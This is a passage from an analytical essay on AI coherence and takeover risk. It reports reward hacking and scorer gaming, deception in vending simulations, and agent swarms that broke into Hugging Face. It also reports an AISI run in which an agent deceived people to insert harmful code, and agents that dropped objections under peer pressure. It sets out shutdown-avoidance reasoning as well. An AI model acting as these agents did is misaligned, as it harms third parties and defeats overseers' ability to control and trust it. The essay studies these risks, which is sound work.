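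Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a dangerous plan. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. It would finish a plan of 160 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, about once in 1,000 attempts. Real agents may do better because they can notice mistakes and recover, or worse because real tasks are messier than tests. The horizons show that agents are getting much better at sticking to a goal someone has given them, but not whether an agent would keep a goal of its own.

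### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a simulated business designed by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, is the best-known test of whether agents stay coherent. In the original version (2025), an agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a small daily fee. Each job was easy, but the agent had to keep doing them over a very long run. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to when the model's memory filled up.

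In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. After failing to restock its vending machine, it decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The agent first made an execution error, but its goal then changed, because it stopped trying to sell anything.

Agents have also failed at running a real shop. Futurism describes a trial in which one AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. The first agent started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

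Newer models do far better in the simulation. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of about $11,182, more than 22 times its starting balance.

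An agent that undid most of its own work couldn't have earned that much. But the figure is an average of five runs, and one of them could have collapsed. Four runs that ended with about $14,000 and one that ended with nothing would give the same average.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can trade with each other. In the round of 24 July 2026, TechFeed reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists what Opus 5 did for its money. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. (TechRepublic connects this conduct with the $11,182 record, but by TechFeed's account that figure comes from the single-player test.)

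Opus 5's misconduct served one aim, so it is poor evidence for the hot mess theory. It is also poor evidence that models develop unwanted goals of their own, because the models were instructed to make money. Hägele and colleagues had excluded this kind of failure from their reassuring prediction, because the model coherently pursues a badly chosen goal that someone gave it. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. That description could still be accurate if the model is honest except in a few situations where dishonesty gives it an advantage.

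More capable models don't always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that three earlier Anthropic models had used deception and sought power to win. It found neither in Opus 4.8, although that model still joined some price cartels. Opus 4.8 also earned less. If honest agents tend to earn less, companies that select agents by profit may unintentionally select for steady misconduct.

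### Losing the goal

Coding agents used by a Replit customer and by Alexey Grigorev deleted the databases they were supposed to be working on, and a single wrong step was enough to do this. Goal drift is slower, and it matters more to the argument about takeover because it affects what the agent is trying to do.

Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift from their goals in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave each agent a goal at the start, then exposed it to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the transcript, so an agent that had been doing one thing for a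 long time tended to keep doing it.

This gives some support to the view that incoherence is reassuring, because an agent that can lose its assigned goal might lose an unwanted one in the same way. But an agent that copies its own past behaviour could also stay on a bad course once it has started. The models are also old. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 uses 60 to 100 million tokens, though the agent doesn't have all of them in its context at once.

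An agent can also drift from a harmless goal to a harmful one. The researchers chose the competing goals in these experiments, but in July 2026 agents picked up competing goals from each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

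OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

How random the attack looks depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 per cent of them took part. By the formula above, their error-incoherence would be at least 0.965, or almost entirely random. But METR also looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of those quickly joined, so their error-incoherence would be below 0.1, or almost entirely systematic.

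Circumstances explain much of the difference. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. The main participants were also agents that used a great deal of reasoning effort. So an agent that had an easy task or stopped early had little occasion to misbehave.

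The 700 decisions weren't independent, either. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of one agent's breakthrough, and they could all see that others were taking part. One agent reasoned that the action was outside its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Some agents refused to join the attack, but neither METR nor OpenAI says how many. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but many of them may have stopped running before it began. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

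### What the agents were after

Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about this scorer so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, before she joined the investigation, she had believed the agents wanted to steal answers.

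METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives per agent. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or making the group more powerful. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

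The agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had reached its answer. They could have received full marks by submitting what they already knew. Instead, many of them worked for days, in OpenAI's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

This is large-scale self-sabotage, but not the kind the reassuring argument depends on. The agents' aim stayed much the same, and they defeated it because of a false belief. Baumeister and Scher would have called this a counterproductive strategy. It also didn't protect Hugging Face, which suffered a serious break-in even though the agents gained nothing from it.

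A superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool about how its test worked. That would prevent this kind of self-defeat without making the AI's underlying aim any safer.

### A disorganised group that repaired itself

OpenAI wrote that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They customarily announced risky plans so that others could veto them, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work after it had asked everyone to leave it alone. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much merely distracted them.

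The agents also fixed some of these problems. When the main message list became too crowded, they created personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages so that others could verify them, though at least one accepted a signature without checking it. Within a few days they had invented rough versions of the rules that human organisations use to limit individual mistakes. Disorder between copies is therefore a weaker safeguard if the copies can talk to each other.

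Some behavior that looks self-defeating in a single agent serves a purpose for the group. Agents volunteered for experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own tasks, to learn something useful to the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs. One agent with a very large budget left worried about giving up its chance, but others urged it on, and it decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Someone who read only that agent's transcript might mistake its behavior for a meltdown.

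The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves also complicates the usual account of instrumental goals, in which an agent avoids being switched off because it can't achieve anything afterwards. Here agents gave up their own runs for an aim that other agents would continue. An aim can outlast any single run if each agent leaves good notes. For example, the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others.

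But some agents were less consistent than others. OpenAI describes one that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first dropped its objection and carried on. This was a clear example of goal drift, and it made the agent more dangerous. Another agent noted that it had "diverged" from its original task into helping the swarm. Part of the agents' training involved working with other agents, which may have made them too ready to follow each other.

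The newcomer that became an organiser was steadier. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test, and assigned agents to check. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its run ended soon afterwards for reasons METR didn't establish. An agent that keeps its aim but drops a method that is no longer useful resembles MIRI's example of Stockfish more than a hot mess.

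### How much the incident can show

METR's account has two weaknesses as evidence about coherence. Most of the 1,300 or so transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse them. METR warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because the agents had used the message board, so METR could learn little from them about the far larger number of agents that never found it.

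Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. OpenAI reports that other agents were still attacking its internal systems a week later. The incident therefore shows a changing group of agents persisting for days, but nobody knows whether they would have continued for months.

Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She points to its scale, the cooperation between agents and how long they pursued an unwanted aim. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, and she expects the most advanced agents to be able to do this within six months. From there, they might gain control over the company's later models.

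A reader of her post offered a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and hiding information or influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. That fits the evidence better than a lasting wish for power. When OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses for its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. An agent with a deeply held goal should behave more consistently across setups, unless it was hiding the goal.

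The simpler explanation isn't very comforting, however, because in the standard argument for catastrophe, an AI would also seize power as a means to some ordinary aim. In July the agents' aim was a good test score. They had no reason to continue after the test, and Cotra observes that they weren't trying hard to deceive people or pursue a long-term plan.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

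Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, about 21 per cent, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Measured across runs, Mythos 5 was inconsistent, with an error-incoherence of about 0.79. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent deceived people and kept going after someone challenged it.

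Comparing tries doesn't reveal this pattern. The agent was again pursuing its assigned goal, to solve the exercise. AISI found that mistakes in the instructions had led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same thing when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

The attempt failed because a person reviewing the code refused to accept it, not because the agent defeated itself. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several of the cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

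AISI advises caution in interpreting so few events. It had switched off some usual safeguards and given the agents internet access, and it couldn't be sure when they understood that their targets were real. An agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would otherwise refuse, although a mistaken agent can do just as much damage. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

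*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI was one of two testing organisations that announced such findings on 4 August, and describes a growing number of similar disclosures. These disclosures show that sustained misconduct is possible in more than one company's models, but not how common it is, because people publish the runs that went wrong and most of these runs took place in hacking tests.

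### Low risk ratings and coherent goals

AI developers have cited incoherence as a reason for reassurance. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage as very low, but not completely negligible. Anthropic based this rating partly on its moderate confidence that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught.

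This argument is more careful than the claim that an incoherent AI would defeat itself. It concerns one model at one time and doesn't depend on goals alone. It seems sound for a model that does something harmful only occasionally and never for long.

The events of July 2026 are consistent with the premise about goals, even for the models involved, because nobody found an agent that brought a dangerous goal to every task. But they weaken the inference from that premise to a low rating. The agents at OpenAI formed a harmful aim during the test, shared it and pursued it for days. Hundreds of copies of a model might work together on a dangerous project when the circumstances encourage them, even if its developer could truthfully report that the model had no consistent dangerous goal.

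The premise about ability has also changed, because agents that can break into another company's systems have some of the skills that complex sabotage requires. However, these agents made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it wasn't running that monitoring on the test.

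OpenAI's response relies more on monitoring its models than on their inclinations. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

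## Whether a superintelligence would stay incoherent

Even if today's agents are incoherent, a superintelligence might not be, because developers correct the incoherence they find in their agents and a sufficiently capable AI might correct its own. Since 2007, several writers have argued that almost any capable agent will become coherent. Critics reply that the theorems behind this prediction prove less than people thought, and that an AI might be unable or unwilling to make itself coherent.

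### Paying to go in circles

The best-known argument starts from preferences that run in a circle. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has the example of an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. He holds A. The dean knows his preferences and offers him C instead, for a bribe of $20. The dean then offers B in place of C, and A in place of B, for another $20 each time. The academic prefers each new contract to the one he holds, so he pays. He ends up with A again, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

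Philosophers call this a money pump. It works because no utility function fits the academic's preferences. A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. Nobody can do this to an agent that ranks the contracts by a utility function, because each swap it pays for gets it a contract with a higher number, so it never returns to the one it started with.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems will converge on one architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on economics. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess program that is also supposed to play checkers. Before each action, the program must choose which game to play and how much weight to give each,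 and a utility function settles this in advance. Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro also gave an example of waste in which nobody cheats the agent. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The example is useful because a superintelligence might never meet anyone clever enough to cheat it.

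Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, extended the argument to spending in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. Buying the transplant and turning down the machine would save fewer people for more money. To avoid every mistake of this kind, Robert must act as if he had one fixed price for a life, even if he never thinks of a price. This holds at least when each purchase is small compared with his budget.

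In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky expects strong, general optimisation to remove any inconsistency in an AI that people could easily predict. The article describes how this might begin. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting desires may notice that it has paid for nothing and change its behaviour, and programmers won't want their AI to spend money on taxi rides that end where they started.

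He claims only that people wouldn't be able to see the remaining lapses in coherence. He doesn't claim that the result would be perfectly coherent, because that would usually take too much computation. In a companion article, he gave a 75 per cent probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone such optimisation. One exception would be a system whose builders got great power out of a fixed set of algorithms and stopped it from changing itself.

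The money-pump argument is convincing for waste that is easy to see and avoid, so it supports coherence in the "counting-down" sense. But an agent can avoid the waste without becoming consistent. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested in his dissertation that people who see that their preferences would lead them into a money pump either change those preferences or refuse to act on some of them. The academic could decline the third swap, keeping his circular preferences and losing at most $40.

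The argument also applies less to goals that change over time. An AI that wants paperclips in January and postage stamps in March may sell its wire-bending machines at a loss, even though its preferences are not circular in either month. Omohundro separately expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification, so in January the AI would try to prevent the change. Its success would depend on how well it could predict and control its own development.

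### Selection by developers and customers

An AI could become coherent without seeking to, if developers discard incoherent systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence in the first comment under Sohl-Dickstein's post, argued that training for useful work also trains for coherence. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets sidetracked and leaves a job unfinished receives no reward, and training makes that behavior less likely.

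This selection gets stronger as tasks get longer. Suppose one model has a 99 per cent chance of staying on track at each step, and another has a 98 per cent chance. On a 10-step job, they succeed about 90 and 82 per cent of the time, a difference many customers wouldn't notice. On a 200-step job, they succeed about 13 and 2 per cent of the time. Companies that sell AI for long, unattended tasks have a strong reason to find and remove small lapses, and the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that they are succeeding.

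But developers and customers can select only for what they see, which is mostly how well a model does the work they give it. This favours internal coordination during a task, but not a single goal that lasts from one task to the next. Customers would much prefer a model that doesn't carry over the previous customer's goals.

The commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* had a similar doubt. This commenter was open to the idea that very capable systems end up pursuing a single goal but had never seen a good analysis supporting it. People get better at any given project as they learn, the commenter argued, but their projects don't seem to contribute more and more to a single larger one. New projects will keep appearing, and a person can take one up without making it fit the others.

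*Contra "Strong Coherence"* is more sceptical. It claims that humans and other animals lack the coherence of an expected-utility maximiser, that deep learning is unlikely to produce it, and that it may be contrary to the nature of general intelligence. The evidence from animals is fairly weak, since no animal has been able to inspect and rewrite its own mind. But it shows that an agent can be very capable without this kind of coherence, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to be different needs a reason beyond coherence being useful.

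### Repairing an engineered mind

Another commenter under Sohl-Dickstein's post thought such a reason might lie in how AIs are built. Human hormones constantly adjust what people want, and brains are hard to alter because they evolved. An AI is an engineered system, so the commenter expected it to be at least slightly easier to tidy, "even if it is a mess of prosaic deep learning". The comment uses terms from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which has this formula:

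rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. If a superintelligence could apply ten times as much skilled effort to its own mind as a person can to theirs, and its mind were half as recalcitrant, it would become more coherent 20 times as fast.

An AI would also have practical advantages over a person trying to become less distractible, who has only one brain to experiment on. The AI could save a copy of itself before changing anything, test the changed version on thousands of problems, and restore the copy if the results were worse.

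However, a language model is engineered only in a loose sense. Nobody chose its billions of parameters one by one, and changing them can have odd side effects. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it hostile in unrelated conversations. A repair can also leave an agent just as inconsistent as before, as in Grace's example of the mind that tried to sort out its tastes in fruit. A superintelligence should understand neural networks much better than people do, but its own network might be much harder to understand.

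An AI that repairs itself also needs a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. If it sometimes writes programs that don't run, it can test whether a change fixed the problem, but no test can determine which of two incompatible goals it should give up. Self-repair is therefore a good reason to expect an AI to become more consistent from one attempt to the next and make fewer slips within a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to have a single goal.

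### What the theorems leave open

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questions the step from coherence to goals. He accepts that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. But as noted earlier, any behaviour fits some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. A theorem about dominated strategies therefore can't rule out such a robot, even though nobody would say it was pursuing a goal.

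*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this argument technically sound but missing an important connection between coherence and goals. One connection is that the theorems become informative once people know what kind of thing an agent cares about. The academic's trades form a circle only because he regards contract A as the same thing at the end as at the beginning. If he had wanted to hold all three contracts in turn, he would have spent his $60 well. Shah later narrowed his conclusion to the claim that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are possible.

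Grace disagreed with him, arguing that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes clear that this force isn't a logical necessity. But an AI that cares about money and notices it is losing money has a reason to change. It would most likely still care about money afterwards, because it has no reason to start caring about the exact record of its own actions.

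So the force acts on whatever goals an agent already has. It could make an AI with several goals trade them off at steadier rates. The AI would then have single-goal coherence in the technical sense, because one utility function would describe it, but that function might still be as complicated as a person's values.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, had a more basic objection. For about 15 years, he wrote, people in AI safety had cited theorems according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. He argued that no such theorems exist. The one people cite most often, by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from four axioms:

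1. **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get Z in both cases.
4. **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

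An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem "makes no reference to dominated strategies". Showing that breaking an axiom can lead an agent to pursue a dominated strategy takes a separate money-pump argument for that axiom, and each argument has its own assumptions.

Some readers found the title misleading because they thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's result was obviously a coherence theorem, and that Yudkowsky had only ever meant a loose family of results about avoiding self-defeating behavior. This disagreement is mostly about what "coherence theorem" means. Thornley says the substantive question is whether sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the four axioms, and his strongest doubts are about completeness.

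Suppose someone can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a musician. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer would make them choose law. For many people it wouldn't, so they don't prefer either career, but they aren't indifferent between them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

A gap can apparently lead to a loss. The person starts with the better-paid law job, swaps it for the music job because they don't prefer either, then swaps the music job for the worse-paid law job for the same reason, and ends up £1,000 a year worse off. Thornley answers that they can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They can still swap the better-paid law job for the music job, but they will then refuse the worse-paid law job. They never have to decide how law compares with music.

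This rule requires a good memory, but a capable AI could have one. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blogger's response to Gustafsson's book, observes that the book's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume complete preferences. If a capable agent can safely leave its preferences incomplete, people have much less reason to expect it to satisfy the other axioms.

### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

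In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley proposed deliberately creating a gap in agents' preferences by training them to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. If such an agent were going to be shut down tomorrow, it would prefer to earn more before then rather than less, and the same would be true if it were going to run for a month. But it would have no preference between stopping tomorrow and running for the month.

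Suppose an AI that runs a shop will earn £100 if its owner switches it off tomorrow and £1,000 if it runs for a month, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could spend £10 on sabotaging the switch, which would reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1 per cent.

| | Leave the switch alone | Sabotage the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings if it stops tomorrow | £100 | £90 |
| Earnings if it runs for a month | £1,000 | £990 |
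| Expected earnings | £550 | £981 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the plans by the last row and sabotages the switch. Thornley's agent compares them only within each of the first two rows. It leaves the switch alone, because that is £10 better in both. The usual instrumental reason to avoid shutdown depends on comparing the value of running with the value of stopping, which this agent doesn't do.

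Making the agent indifferent would be less robust than leaving a gap in its preferences. If it were exactly indifferent between stopping tomorrow with £100 and running for a month with £1,000, it would have to prefer running for a month with £1,001 to stopping tomorrow with £100. It would then have a reason to protect itself whenever business was slightly better than expected. With a gap, the extra pound would not make it prefer the longer run.

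*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley et al., 2024) tests a training method on agents that collect coins in small grids and can press a button to delay their own shutdown. The method reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats a running time it has already chosen in the same series of attempts. The agents learned to collect coins effectively whichever running time they chose, and to choose the running time more or less at random. Agents trained with ordinary rewards tended to settle on one running time.

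An agent that moves around a small grid is far simpler than a superintelligence, and an agent might lose the gaps in its preferences as it became more capable. John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a reason to expect this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee in which each member can veto any change. The members can often do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes, each in return for a chance of getting what it wants. After enough of these deals, the committee acts like a single agent with complete preferences. Thornley's rule shows that an agent can keep its gaps without losing money, but a clever agent might still see an advantage in closing them.

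The gap also has to be narrow. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, as Thornley notes in a comment about another design. An agent with gaps between all its plans would have no reason to run the shop well.

The proposal departs from textbook coherence, but it has little to do with self-sabotage. The shop AI never undoes its own work, and for any given running time it earns as much as it can. It is well coordinated internally, even though it lacks one complete set of preferences. In the experiments, each agent's running time varied by design from one try to the next, so a measure that rewarded consistency across tries would have penalized this safety feature.

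### How rare optimisers are

Hägele and colleagues start from how a language model works, rather than from preferences as von Neumann's theorem does. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its present state shapes its next state, because each word it writes changes the text from which it produces the next one. They argue that making a generic dynamical system act as an optimiser is very hard, and gets harder as models gain more possible states and actions.

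Their claim that optimisers of a fixed objective have "measure zero" does not rule out someone building one deliberately. A dart that lands at a random point on a square has zero probability of hitting a particular line exactly, but a person can still place a pencil on that line.

Much also depends on what counts as an optimiser. A perfect optimiser has to take the best direction at every point, but a passable one only has to go somewhat downhill, and on a smooth slope half of all directions do. Suppose someone divides each dimension of a landscape into ten parts and picks a random direction for every cell. In two dimensions there are 100 cells, so the chance that every direction leads downhill is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. In three dimensions there are 1,000 cells, and the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

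This fits the claim in the researchers' blog post that the number of constraints often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But these chances, however tiny, aren't zero. A dangerous AI also wouldn't need to be a perfect optimiser, and a passable one usually remains passable after a small disturbance.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM's only answer to the measure-zero claim was Claude's reply that training isn't a random draw. He focused on the "Hot Mess" paper's weaker statement that people shouldn't expect AIs to act as optimisers "without considerable effort". He thought this might be trivially true, but AI companies are making that effort.

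The researchers also wrote that people shouldn't expect optimisation to be easier to train than other properties. RobertM said there are reasons to think otherwise but didn't list them. One plausible reason is that an optimiser's habits, such as noticing a setback and trying another approach, help with nearly every task, so a model practises them whether it is writing software or planning a delivery route. It practises a particular value, such as respect for privacy, only when that value comes up.

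The dynamical-systems argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence will pursue one goal perfectly. It is much weaker evidence about whether training can produce an AI that pursues its goals well enough to be dangerous, and it is no reason to expect an AI's errors to cancel out its successes.

### An AI that fears its successor

Even an AI that could improve itself might decide not to. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that such an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable version of itself that people have to fear AI. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to disable it, the new AI destroys the creator.

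Copying the goal wouldn't necessarily help. If the first AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a second AI with a copy of that rule gets credit only for its own, so the first has built a stronger competitor for the same metal. The first AI could try to make both systems serve literally the same goal, or alter its own code instead of building a separate successor. Salib argues that either way it would mostly face the same difficulties as human developers.

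An AI's behaviour would then depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the improved version. It may improve itself carelessly if it can do so before it can see the danger, but it can proceed safely if it can already align its successor. Salib thinks AIs are more likely to recognise the danger before they can solve it, since people of ordinary intelligence understand the alignment problem and nobody has solved it. He predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

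Developers can keep improving AIs even if the AIs would prefer otherwise, and Salib accepts that people might build a superintelligence without help from AI. He also has to explain why AIs wouldn't race each other as companies do, and he cites game theory research suggesting that AIs could cooperate to avoid a race more easily than people can.

Salib is mostly concerned with gains in capability, which are different from making one's preferences consistent. Some repairs wouldn't endanger any of the AI's goals, such as better note-taking for an AI that keeps losing track of its instructions. But an AI that reconciles conflicting goals may have to give up some of them, and then Salib's worry applies.

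Salib's argument is hard to use as a prediction of lasting incoherence, though. An AI fears a successor with different goals only if it cares which goals its successor has. An AI whose aims drift from week to week has little to protect, and so hardly any reason to refuse repairs. The argument therefore applies best to AIs that are already fairly coherent, since they have a reason to stay as they are.

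### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for the kind of coherence that the theorems describe. They gave the models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as a change in the world or receiving a sum of money, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as having no preference.

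The researchers then tried to fit a utility function to each model's answers. They gave every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted how often the model would choose X over Y:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) ÷ √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If X has a mean utility of 1, Y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose X about 84 per cent of the time.

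Such functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences, which were rarely circular. If a model decided every comparison by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular, like the academic's contracts, in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. These models also valued gambles at roughly the average value of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

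Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as Omohundro had predicted of systems with utility functions.

These results are hard to reconcile with Sohl-Dickstein's survey if "coherent" means that one utility function explains a system's choices. They don't contradict the error-incoherence results, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes on a chemistry problem. The rankings also come from questionnaires, and in more open-ended decisions the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. A model might also rank outcomes consistently because it has learned to imitate consistent human opinions, without being inclined to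 bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised the method because models' apparent values changed a great deal with small changes in how researchers asked about them. When the three revisited the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, it mostly did. Forcing a choice can make a slight preference look like a firm exchange rate. This seriously weakens the claim about American and Japanese lives. It does less damage to the finding about circles, because arbitrary answers would have produced more circles in the larger models, not fewer.

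The forced choice also hides the kind of preference gap Thornley wants. A model that can't compare two outcomes still has to name one, and if it names each about half the time, the fitted function gives them roughly equal values. Researchers could distinguish a gap from indifference by making one outcome slightly better and asking again. An indifferent model should now choose the improved outcome nearly every time, while a model with a gap should still sometimes choose the other.
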